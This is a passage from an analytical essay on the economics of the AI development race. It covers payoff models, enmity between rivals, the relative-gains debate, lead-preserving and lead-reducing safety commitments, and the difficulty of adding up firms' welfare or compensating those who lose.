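If the race has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a laboratory that is certain to win it has an expected payoff of 0.25 × 0.956 × 4, or about 0.96. The common rule takes away the laboratory's whole advantage but raises its expected payoff to 0.94 × 0.84 × 2, or about 1.58.

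If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, the race is worth 0.75 × 0.956 × (1 + 3*p*). Even if the rule removed all risk and delay did not reduce its payoff of 2, a laboratory with *p* above about 0.60 would do worse under the rule than in the race. If both outcomes arrive after 18 months and are discounted equally, the threshold is 0.56.

With less generous assumptions, the limit is lower still. Gan puts the remaining risk under the common rule at 3.8 percent, and the paper's formula for arrival dates implies a period of about 48 months. Under these assumptions, a laboratory with odds above 0.46 would prefer the race. The racing hurdle of 1.7 percent implies a κ of about 0.01, so in the logit contest a laboratory would need a lead of more than four years over two level rivals to have such odds. For a front-runner with odds that high, however it got them, the choice depends largely on the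 risk of catastrophe in a race, which nobody knows.

### Racing when the prize is not worth having

Gan's laboratories gain from reaching the end of the race, as long as they survive. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that firms may race even without such a gain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Firms in the model divide limited resources between safety and speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first. The expected value of reaching AGI is positive for a firm below a critical market size and negative above it, but firms race even when it is negative.

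Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose that winning safely is worth 100 to a firm, that a catastrophe is worth −60, and that whoever gets to AGI first has a 70 percent chance of causing one. The firm's expected payoff is 30 − 42, or −12, if it gets there first and −42 if a rival does. It would rather be first than second, but it would most prefer that nobody got there, which has a payoff of zero. The two-developer example has no such outcome, since one of the two always leads if there is no catastrophe.

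This is a stag hunt, so no firm has a reason to race alone. A commitment under which nobody reached AGI would therefore be better than a race for every firm, even one that was sure to win. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) also describes firms that race at an expected loss under a shared risk of ruin, and derives how much private liability for a disaster would make waiting worthwhile again.

According to UChicago News, a firm that can credibly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Gan's results are less encouraging. When one of three laboratories slows to the common pace alone, the other two cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the industry gets 27 percent of the full risk reduction. If the prize is small compared with what a company is worth without it, rivals may even speed up when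 one company slows down slightly.

Economists also disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they do, because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two laboratories to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. But in Polborn's model of dangerous contests, in *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), extra players reduce recklessness. All players in that model choose the same level of activity, even if they value winning differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be an equilibrium. If AI development is like that, one developer with an unusually strong desire to win could determine how active all the others are.

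### Enmity

Enmity is how much worse a developer considers a rival's success than its own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) included it in an early model of an AI race. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if another team succeeds. A team with zero enmity therefore does not care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

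Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. The team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*n* × enmity), capped at 1. With two teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent at an enmity of 1 and zero at an enmity of 0.5. With five teams, it rises to 80 percent and 60 percent, respectively.

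The payoff *s* × *w* in the two-developer example is already at the top of this scale, because it gives a safe world led by the rival the same value as a catastrophe. Making second place worth half as much as first corresponds to an enmity of 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph, but leave them out of the paper. To include such developers, subtract *e* times the rival's payoff from the developer's own:

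*u* = *s* × *w* − *e* × *s* × (1 − *w*).

This extra enmity is written *e*. The original example has *e* = 0, and a developer with any positive *e* prefers a catastrophe to a safe world led by its rival. That preference is hard to believe of a company if catastrophe means human extinction. It is easier to believe if a catastrophe is an accident that ruins both companies, or if the developer thinks its rival's victory would be a disaster for the world.

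The term after the minus sign is the chance that the rival leads a safe world. It doesn't depend on how much the rival would enjoy that, so *e* describes one developer's own preferences and requires no comparison between the two developers.

A developer that gains from a commitment in the original example will reject it if *e* exceeds its own gain divided by its rival's. Catch-up raises the leader's original payoff by 0.03 and the follower's by 0.27, so the leader rejects it if *e* exceeds 0.11. Equal slowdown raises the follower's payoff by 0.09 and the leader's by 0.21, so the follower rejects it if *e* exceeds 0.43. The follower's odds against its rival have not changed, but it is more likely to see its rival win because the world is safer.

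If *e* is 0.5 for both developers, they cannot agree on either of these outcomes, but they could agree on one in between, such as odds of 0.63 for the leader. The table shows the leader's odds that both developers would accept if survival rises to 0.90.

| Enmity *e* of both developers | Lowest acceptable odds for the leader | Highest acceptable odds for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.467 | 0.800 |
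| 0.25 | 0.533 | 0.733 |
| 0.50 | 0.578 | 0.689 |
| 0.75 | 0.610 | 0.657 |
| 1 | 0.633 | 0.633 |

Some division of the odds benefits both developers for every *e* below 1. At *e* = 1, the leader's payoff is *s* × (2*w* − 1), where *w* is the leader's odds, and the follower's payoff is the negative of that, so whatever one gains the other loses. No commitment can then be a Pareto improvement, however much safer it makes the world, and every outcome is Pareto-efficient, including the race. If *w* is 0.633, both developers are exactly as well off as in the race, so neither has a reason to sign.

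Enmity can also depend on how much the winner keeps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong and colleagues' model a pledge that whoever wins will donate a share of its extraordinary profits to good causes. Losers then mind losing less, because part of the winnings goes to something they value too.

In the version of the model where every team knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, up to 1. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3. Suppose the firms pledge that the winner will donate half of its prize to causes they value at 60 percent of a prize of their own. The prize is then worth 0.8 to the winner, but effective enmity falls to 0.625 and the safety level rises to 0.48. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to about 0.38,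 and the runner-up's from zero to 0.14. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs it, so no firm risks being the only one to give up its profits. However, it depends on the winner keeping its promise after becoming very powerful, which Bova and colleagues recognize as a problem.

### The relative-gains debate

Political scientists have had a similar argument about states. Joseph Grieco, a realist, held that a state will turn down an agreement that benefits it if its partner gains much more and could later convert the difference into military or bargaining power. According to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on Grieco's work, his formula for a state's utility is

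*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap. Dividing by 1 + *k* turns this into own gain minus *e* times the partner's gain, with *e* = *k* / (1 + *k*). The leader would reject catch-up if *k* were above 0.125, and the follower would reject equal slowdown if *k* were above 0.75. But *e* stays below 1 for every finite *k*. A state or developer with Grieco's preferences can therefore be very hard to satisfy, but there is always some division of the odds that it and a like-minded rival would both prefer to the race.

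The limiting case is parties that care only about relative position. Open University's *China and the USA* argues that such states would agree only to changes that leave their relative position unchanged. In the two-developer example at *e* = 1, an equal slowdown leaves the odds at 0.70 and 0.30 but benefits only the leader, because a lead is worth more in a world that is likely to survive. To keep the developers' relative position unchanged, the leader's odds would have to fall to 0.633.

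*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) objects to the distinction between absolute and relative gains, arguing that dividing a good is always a relative matter. When China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border in 1993, China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted, regardless of any goodwill that followed. Developers likewise divide the odds of leadership between them, but both can have more safety at once, which is why a commitment can change the odds and still benefit everyone.

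*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) argues that concern for relative gains limits cooperation less than realists claim. With two states, this concern does impede cooperation and can justify treating their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. But it matters much less if the situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma in absolute terms, and less still with more than two competitors.

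The two-developer example shows how enmity can create a prisoner's dilemma. The leader gained from breaching an equal slowdown only if its odds rose above 0.84, and the follower only if its odds rose above 0.36. If a breach would raise their odds to 0.82 and 0.34, both keep to the agreement as long as they trust each other. If *e* is 0.25, the thresholds fall to 0.80 and 0.32, and each does better by breaking the agreement. This little enmity is enough because the odds after a breach were already within 0.02 of the original thresholds. If a breach raised their odds by only a percentage point or two, the same enmity would not make it worthwhile.

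Snidal's result about the number of states may be less reassuring for AI than for trade. Two states that sign a trade deal can gain an advantage over all the states that did not, whereas two developers that slow down share the extra safety with everyone and fall behind the developers that keep going. Snidal also allows that relative gains may affect cooperation when a small number of states are the most central, and the companies at the frontier fit that description.

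Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face, whereas earlier work had assumed it was part of their preferences. A state that wants only its own security or wealth will still worry about a rival's gains if the rival could use them against it. Developers can be in the same position, since a company that gets ahead can earn more, buy more computing power and use its better models to build the next ones. A developer can therefore fear losing future odds or profits without disliking its rival. An estimate of *w* as a developer's chance of ending up as the leader already includes this concern, so adding enmity for the same reason would count it twice.

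Grieco, Powell and Snidal replied to one another in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal responded with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the disputed assumptions.

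Concern for relative gains may also slow cooperation without preventing it. Ebina (2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス* ("Relative gains and the dynamics of international negotiation"), modelled governments that choose negotiators and bargain repeatedly. The governments can reach a Pareto-optimal outcome however much they care about relative gains. But the more they care, the smaller each improvement is, so they need many more rounds of talks and have less reason to hold the next one.

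## Commitments that keep or reduce a leader's advantage

A commitment is lead-preserving if all developers slow down and the gap between them stays the same. It is lead-reducing if the follower closes some or all of the gap. The two-developer example includes both cases, as an equal slowdown and as catch-up, but it only assigns odds to each outcome. Fudenberg and Koh derive payoffs from what firms earn over time, so their model can be used to work out how much of its lead a firm would give up for safety and whether its rival would keep to the agreement afterwards.

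### Two firms and a safety threshold

Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and a firm's capability *A* is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. A firm races when it moves at speed 1, and paces when it is on the threshold and moves at speed *g* to stay there.

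There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A follower racing to catch up therefore adds no risk until it reaches the leader's level. A pause does not remove the risk immediately, because a capability above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

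Until a disaster, firm *i* earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), with α > β > 0.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at rate *r*. A disaster matters to them only through lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

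### When firms race and when they pace

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and threshold, and no firm can gain by changing its strategy in any situation. They compare a racing pattern, in which both firms always go at full speed, with a pacing pattern. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races until it draws level, the leader holds back at some point to let it catch up, and both then move along with the threshold. The leader's restraint is thus lead-reducing, and it ends up with no lead.

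Which pattern can be an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard under which racing from the threshold would have the same value as under the actual hazard, which may grow with distance.

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | No | Yes |

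When two firms both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) than when both pace. If the hazard is smaller than this difference, the game is a Deadlock. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress still hurts it. If the hazard exceeds this larger amount, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while, whatever its rival does.

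The cutoffs differ by (1 − *g*)β, so a middle region exists only because rivals take profit from each other. In that region, two tied firms both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. If only one slows down, the frontier advances as fast as before, so that firm loses ground without making the world safer.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold. At *g* = 0.5 the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so pacing and racing are both equilibria. At *g* = 0.6 the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Safety research can therefore end a race without any agreement, but it may not. If the hazard starts at zero and rises slowly enough with distance, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

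The pacing pattern does not always lead to pacing. If the firms start too far above the threshold, they keep racing, because waiting for safety would sacrifice too much growth and expose them to too much risk in the meantime. A leader that starts moderately above the threshold may race a little further before stopping.

### What a small lead is worth

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 1/2 and a hazard that rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Payoffs are expected discounted profits per unit of a firm's own initial profit flow.

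If the firms start level on the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)), or 1/2.5 = 0.400, to each. Racing forever is worth 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + 0.9), or 1/2.9 = 0.345. Each firm gains about 16 percent by pacing instead of racing.

Suppose the leader is on the threshold and the follower is 0.10 behind. Fudenberg and Koh report that the leader's payoff is 0.3448 if it races at once and 0.3396 if it lets the follower catch up before racing resumes. The other entries are calculated from their formulas and do not appear in the paper.

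| What the firms do | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at once | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Follower catches up, then both race | 0.340 | 0.428 |
| Follower catches up, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| Both pace and the gap stays at 0.10 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The leader initially earns about 35 percent more than the follower, so 0.400 is more money for the leader than for the follower.

The leader's 0.370 reflects a pause in its profit growth while the follower catches up. The follower gains on the leader at a speed of 1/2, so catching up takes 0.2 units of time. During that time, the growth from the leader's own progress just offsets the damage from its rival's. Once the firms are level, the leader's profit grows as it would have with the lead intact, but from a base about 10 percent lower.

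If the leader slows down and both firms race once they are level, the leader gets 0.3396, which is less than it would get by racing immediately. Whether it slows down therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do 0.2 units of time later.

More generally, if the follower closes an amount *x* of the gap and both firms then pace, the leader's payoff is

1/3 + (0.400 − 1/3) × *e*^(−6*x*).

This equals the 0.345 from racing when *x* is about 0.29, a limit also calculated from the paper's formulas. A leader 0.20 ahead would accept a full catch-up, while a leader 0.50 ahead would refuse one but still accept a commitment that reduced its lead by up to 0.29.

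If the firms pace and keep the gap between them, each gets 0.400, whatever the size of the gap. In this case, a lead-preserving commitment is therefore a Pareto improvement on the race at any gap, while a lead-reducing commitment is one only up to a certain gap. The two are equally safe because neither lets the frontier pass the threshold. At a gap of 0.10, both commitments improve on the race, and the firms disagree only about which to choose. The leader prefers the lead-preserving commitment, which gives it 0.400 rather than 0.370, and the follower prefers the lead-reducing one, which gives it 0.469 rather than 0.400.

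### An improvement that the follower wants to break

A commitment is self-enforcing if each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, given how the others would respond. A commitment can be an improvement without being self-enforcing. Under a lead-preserving commitment, for example, the follower gets 0.400 instead of 0.345. But if the leader keeps pacing regardless, the follower can get 0.469 by racing until it has caught up, without raising the risk of disaster.

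If the leader threatens to respond to any breach by racing immediately and permanently, a breach would lower the follower's payoff to 0.345, so the follower does better by keeping the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh prove a similar result for firms that start in equal positions. If the hazard's maximum is low enough, the threat of a permanent race sustains pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing, at the start and at every later point.

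The threat works only if the leader would carry it out. When the hazard is between the cutoffs, the leader would do so, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Above the upper cutoff, a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium, so the follower has reason to doubt the threat. A higher hazard makes pacing in general easier to sustain but may make it harder to keep a follower behind the leader.

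### Hidden internal models

The leader also has to notice a breach before it can respond. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag before firms learn of each other's progress, assuming that new models stay internal for a fixed time and bring neither profit nor risk until deployment. Joint pacing survives any lag if the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, but fails however short the lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff.

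Between the cutoffs, where joint pacing needs a short enough lag, their result assumes a ceiling on the hazard, so it does not cover the case above, in which the hazard rises without limit. It does cover a constant hazard of 0.9 with the other numbers unchanged. For firms that start level, a firm that races in secret for a time *L*, until its rival finds out and races as well, then gets

0.417 − 0.072 × *e*^(−2.4*L*).

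This exceeds the 0.400 from pacing if *L* is longer than about 0.61. By then the cheating firm has built a lead of about 0.30.

The formula also holds for a leader that breaks a lead-preserving commitment, but a follower that breaks one gets

0.667 − 0.322 × *e*^(−1.5*L*),

as long as it has not drawn level before the leader responds. This exceeds 0.400 once *L* is longer than about 0.125, roughly a fifth of the time that it takes to tempt the leader. (These figures, too, are arithmetic from the model and not results in the paper, and the model's units of time do not correspond to months or years.) The follower is tempted sooner because its secret progress brings it closer to the leader without pushing the frontier above the threshold.

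A commitment that preserves the leader's advantage may therefore need embedded evaluators at the follower even more than at the leader, although the leader's models are the dangerous ones.

### Taking turns

Pacing is not always efficient, because two firms can sometimes both earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for the case where the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ between the two cutoffs and *r* + λ is less than α. Under these conditions, a firm's discounted profit grows while it races alone, even after allowing for the chance of disaster. The firms' strategies can depend on the whole history of the game, including who broke which promise, and any departure from the schedule starts a permanent race.

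The worked case does not meet the condition, since 3 + 0.9 is more than 2. The condition does hold, for example, when α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 1.2, *g* = 1/2 and λ = 0.6. Pacing is then worth 1.43 to each firm, and the schedule in Fudenberg and Koh's proof is worth more than 5. But the first firm stays above the threshold for its whole turn, which lasts four units of time, and the chance of a disaster before the turn ends is 91 percent. The schedule's expected profit is high only because a firm that survives becomes enormously profitable.

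Pacing is inefficient for the two firms in this case because both prefer the schedule. Anyone outside the agreement who would suffer from the disaster without sharing in the profits would disagree. If the hazard is low enough and the firms discount the future heavily enough, no schedule or threat can replace the race.

### A follower that agrees to stay behind

In a preliminary draft of *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study another way to preserve a lead. In their model, two states can each do research that brings them closer to transformative AI, but neither knows how far away it is. The first state to reach it gains from then on, and the other loses. Any research can also cause a failure that harms both.

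Stafford and Trager analyse a pact between two states in which the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays constant. The follower saves the cost of research, and both states suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting. If either breaks the pact, both go back to racing. Stafford and Trager took the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology in return for not pursuing them.

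In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases, both states accept the pact if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the follower prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If the leader is three or more ahead, the leader prefers to race because it will probably win anyway and need not share anything. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when the stakes of coming first are high and ordinary advances are valuable enough that even a distant follower would keep doing research. If ordinary advances are worth little, a large gap is enough to prevent a race, because the follower either accepts the pact or drops out.

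In Fudenberg and Koh's worked case, by contrast, both firms gain from preserving the gap, however large it is. The results differ because Stafford and Trager's pact preserves the gap in knowledge but not the odds of winning. The follower gives up any chance it had of reaching transformative AI first, and the leader becomes certain to win. In terms of the two-developer example, the leader's *w* rises to 1, and a follower that cares only about leading would not accept that for any increase in safety alone.

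The same problem can arise without a pact to stop research. If all developers agree to keep the present gap in capability, a follower that was about to overtake the leader loses its chance to do so. The follower's chance of taking the lead in a race already reflects how fast it has been gaining, so a commitment can preserve the leader's lead in capability and still shift the odds towards the leader.

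### Uniform rules with unequal effects

A rule that applies equally to every firm can preserve or reduce a lead, depending on what it limits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rule that forbids any firm to go above the safety threshold limits the level of capability, so a leader on the threshold has to pace while the follower is free to catch up. A rule that forbids any firm to move faster than *g* limits growth instead and preserves the gap. Under either rule, a leader on the threshold can't create any danger, but by the earlier arithmetic, a leader that is 0.50 ahead would rather race than accept the limit on capability, and would welcome the limit on growth.

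Proposals by real developers differ in the same way. Altman and Brockman want a cap on how far AI may surpass humans. This limits the level of capability, and the most advanced developer reaches the cap first. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days instead limits growth in capability.

Limits on computing power can set a common ceiling or require an equal percentage cut. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI computing power at about nine to one. If two developers differed by that much, a ceiling at the smaller one's level would eliminate the larger one's advantage, while halving each developer's computing power would keep the ratio at nine to one.

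**Waiting periods.** A limit on growth does not always preserve a lead. Suppose one developer builds a new generation of models every four months and another every eight months, and a waiting period adds two and a half months to each cycle. If each generation still brings the same improvement, the faster developer's progress slows by 38 percent and the slower one's by 24 percent. The effect also depends on how much a developer uses its models to build their successors, since one that hardly does so loses little by waiting.

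How much a pause sets a developer back also depends on what other work it can do in the meantime. Anthropic has continued smaller-scale internal research during its six-week postponement of training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That research offsets part of the delay. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from expanding capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance. A rival with fewer projects, or with staff who are harder to reassign, would lose more from the same six-week delay.

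A capability threshold stops the leader first, but it may reduce the lead only temporarily. Suppose that certification takes three months and that the leader reaches the threshold six months before the follower. The gap shrinks to three months while the leader waits, then returns to six months when the follower has to wait as well. The leader can lose its whole lead if certification requires a safety method that nobody has invented yet. If the leader needs nine months to find one and then publishes it, both developers can pass the threshold on the same day.

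A threshold's effect also depends on which capability it measures. If two developers are equally advanced overall, but one is stronger in cybersecurity and the other in biology, a threshold for cyberattack skills alone would slow the first and give the second time to move ahead. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models after pretraining has improved, and has proposed this as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A limit based on perplexity after pretraining would restrict developers that are best at pretraining more than those that make most of their progress in later stages. Developers therefore have an interest in proposing measures on which they are not about to reach the limit, whether or not that was OpenAI's reason.

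**Release delays.** Holding back finished models can also slow a leader's followers, because they learn from what the leader releases. They can train on its outputs (distillation) and copy methods it has shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. If American laboratories held their models back for another six months, Chinese ones would have about six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or even widen.

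ChinaTalk expects limits on American laboratories' inputs, such as computing power, to reduce their lead, but by less than one might think. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a laboratory that gives up half its computing power falls behind by only about a third of a step. These are estimates, and they concern one country slowing down while the other does not. But the argument about releases applies equally to two developers under a common rule, since a mandatory delay before release could protect the leader from followers that depend on its published models, and so preserve a lead that would otherwise shrink.

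Audits and certifications can cost a small developer about as much as a large one. According to Ya Libnan, David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called the requirements in Amodei's plan "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models. He argued that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Sacks was mainly concerned about start-ups, but fixed costs can also put smaller signatories at a disadvantage. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a developer that earns $10 billion spends 0.5 percent of its revenue on it, while one that earns $500 million spends 10 percent. If each model needs its own audit, a developer with twenty specialized models may pay far more than one with a single general model.

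A smaller developer may still gain from such a rule. In the two-developer example, the follower is better off with audits unless the cost of compliance cuts its chance of leading from 0.30 to below 0.257. If that chance falls but stays above 0.257, both developers gain from the audits, and the leader gains more than it would if compliance cost nothing.

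## Adding up gains and compensating those who lose

In the two-developer example, the leader prefers an equal slowdown to catch-up, and the follower prefers catch-up. The sum of their payoffs depends on the unit used for each developer, which is arbitrary, so choosing the outcome with the highest total isn't a sound way to settle such disagreements.

### Totals and arbitrary units

| Outcome | Total, payoffs as given | Total, follower's payoffs tripled | Total, leader's payoffs tripled |
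|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| Audits only | 0.70 | 1.12 | 1.68 |
| Equal slowdown | 0.90 | 1.44 | 2.16 |
| Catch-up | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Leader pause | 0.95 | 2.09 | 1.71 |

Tripling all of a developer's payoffs changes none of its choices, but it can change which option has the highest total. Leader pause has the highest total if the follower's payoffs are tripled, and equal slowdown has the highest if the leader's are. Equal slowdown overtakes leader pause once the leader's payoffs are multiplied by more than 1.2.

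Maximizing the sum of the unscaled payoffs means choosing the safest outcome, regardless of who leads. This is because the developers' chances of leading add up to 1, so the sum is *s*, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. That may be a good rule, but it is not neutral, and it needs its own justification because it does not follow from what the developers want.

Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared adding up different people's gains to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Getting a single reading requires weighting the thermometers, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer any one set of weights, including equal weights.

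### Robbins and his critics

The economist Lionel Robbins had made the objection famous earlier in the 1930s. Many British economists then argued that taxing the rich to help the poor raises total welfare, because an extra pound means less to a rich person. In a passage quoted in Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*, Robbins replied that people can check claims about their own satisfaction by introspection or observation, but nobody can look into another person's mind. The argument for the tax therefore assumes that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and Robbins considered the justification for this assumption "more ethical than scientific".

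Robbins still favoured making the assumption and only wanted economists to admit that they were making it. In a 1938 comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), he called the practical implications of his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". Even Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had doubts about adding up different people's happiness: "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears" (quoted in Binmore, 2009, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*).

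Robbins's ethical assumption is harder to defend for companies than for people. Most people accept that human beings should count equally, but hardly anyone thinks that a company with 500 employees should count as much as one with 50,000, or that a company's wish to lead a market deserves moral weight in itself.

Most economists accept Robbins's position, according to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, an essay that argues against it. Others have held that at least some comparisons are possible. According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, Ian Little maintained that they are ordinary empirical judgements, since anyone can see from people's reactions that a dollar means more to a poor man than to a rich one. Abba Lerner argued that if we have no reason to think one person has a greater capacity for satisfaction than another, we can do no better than treat their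 capacities as equal.

John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that we compare people's satisfactions by imagining ourselves in each person's place, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. Tastes have causes, such as biology and upbringing, so someone who knew enough about those causes could in principle make the comparison accurately. But a company has no feelings to imagine. We can imagine being its founder, an engineer or a shareholder, though that compares people rather than companies, and the result may depend on which person we choose.

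Amartya Sen gave a more useful reply here, around 1970, which was that comparisons can be partial. We can agree that the weight of one party's gain relative to another's lies within some range, even if we can't say exactly what it is. Suppose a unit of the leader's payoff counts for at least half as much as a unit of the follower's and at most twice as much. We can then rank three of the six pairs of outcomes that the Pareto test could not. At every weight in the range, leader pause has a higher total than either the race or audits only, and catch-up has a higher total than audits only. The order of equal slowdown, catch-up and leader pause still depends on the weight.

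Rough agreement about weights would therefore be enough to reject the two least safe outcomes, but not to choose among the three efficient ones. Somebody would still have to justify the range of weights, which is no easier for companies than justifying equal weights.

### Adding up profits

Profits, unlike utility, have a common unit. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, modern economics rests on two axioms that do not fit together well: that utility records only a person's own ranking of options, and that money can be measured, added and compared.

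In the earlier example, the leader earns $12 billion a year and the follower $3 billion, or $7 billion each once their models are level. Suppose the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.60 in a race and 0.90 under catch-up, and that a catastrophe wipes out all profits. Expected yearly profits are then as follows.

| | Leader | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | $7.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $9.0 billion |
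| Catch-up | $6.3 billion | $6.3 billion | $12.6 billion |

The leader loses $0.9 billion and the follower gains $4.5 billion, so together they gain $3.6 billion. If we ignored the risk of catastrophe, catch-up would appear to lower the companies' combined total from $15 billion to $14 billion.

Multiplying profits by the chance of survival counts the value of survival only through its effect on profits. The total ignores the fact that founders and employees also want to stay alive, and it leaves out aims other than profit. For example, a developer that considers itself the safest company to lead the field may regard losing the lead as bad for the world, whatever happens to its earnings.

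A dollar total also doesn't measure total welfare. A billion dollars might save a start-up from bankruptcy but make little difference to Google. Even for a single developer, the dollar value of a commitment depends on how it is measured. A follower short of cash might be able to pay at most $2 billion for a commitment, yet refuse to give it up for less than $5 billion once it was in force. Economists call versions of these amounts the compensating and equivalent variation, and there are reasonable arguments for using either.

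Changes in relative prices can also make money gains hard to add up. According to the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, money gains add up consistently if there is only one good or if relative prices stay the same. A cap on training runs might well make AI chips cheaper relative to, say, the time of skilled evaluators. The value of a developer's gain would then depend on whether it was measured at prices from before or after the cap. In 1974 Robin Boadway constructed a case in which the parties' money gains add up to a positive total even though the winners could not compensate the losers.

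### Could the winners compensate the losers?

In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed a test that doesn't require comparing people's utilities. A change passes if those who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and hurt landowners. He thought an economist could recommend repeal by showing that consumers would still be ahead after compensating the landowners in full. He considered it a political question whether the landowners should actually be paid.

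HET Website attributes a different test to Hicks, in which a change passes if the losers could not bribe the winners to give it up. But in his 1939 paper, Hicks used Kaldor's version, approving any reorganization that would leave a net advantage even if the losers were compensated.

Catch-up passes both tests in the dollar example. If the follower paid the leader between $1 billion and $5 billion a year after catching up, both would do better than in a race. The follower would need at least $7.5 billion a year from the leader to give up catch-up and go back to racing, but the leader would pay at most $1.5 billion.

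If nobody compensates the leader, though, it is $0.9 billion a year worse off, and the fact that the follower could have compensated it gives it no reason to sign. Little made the same complaint about changes that make the rich so much richer that they could more than compensate the poor, but won't. Hicks wrote that because reformers usually left the losers uncompensated, economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name".

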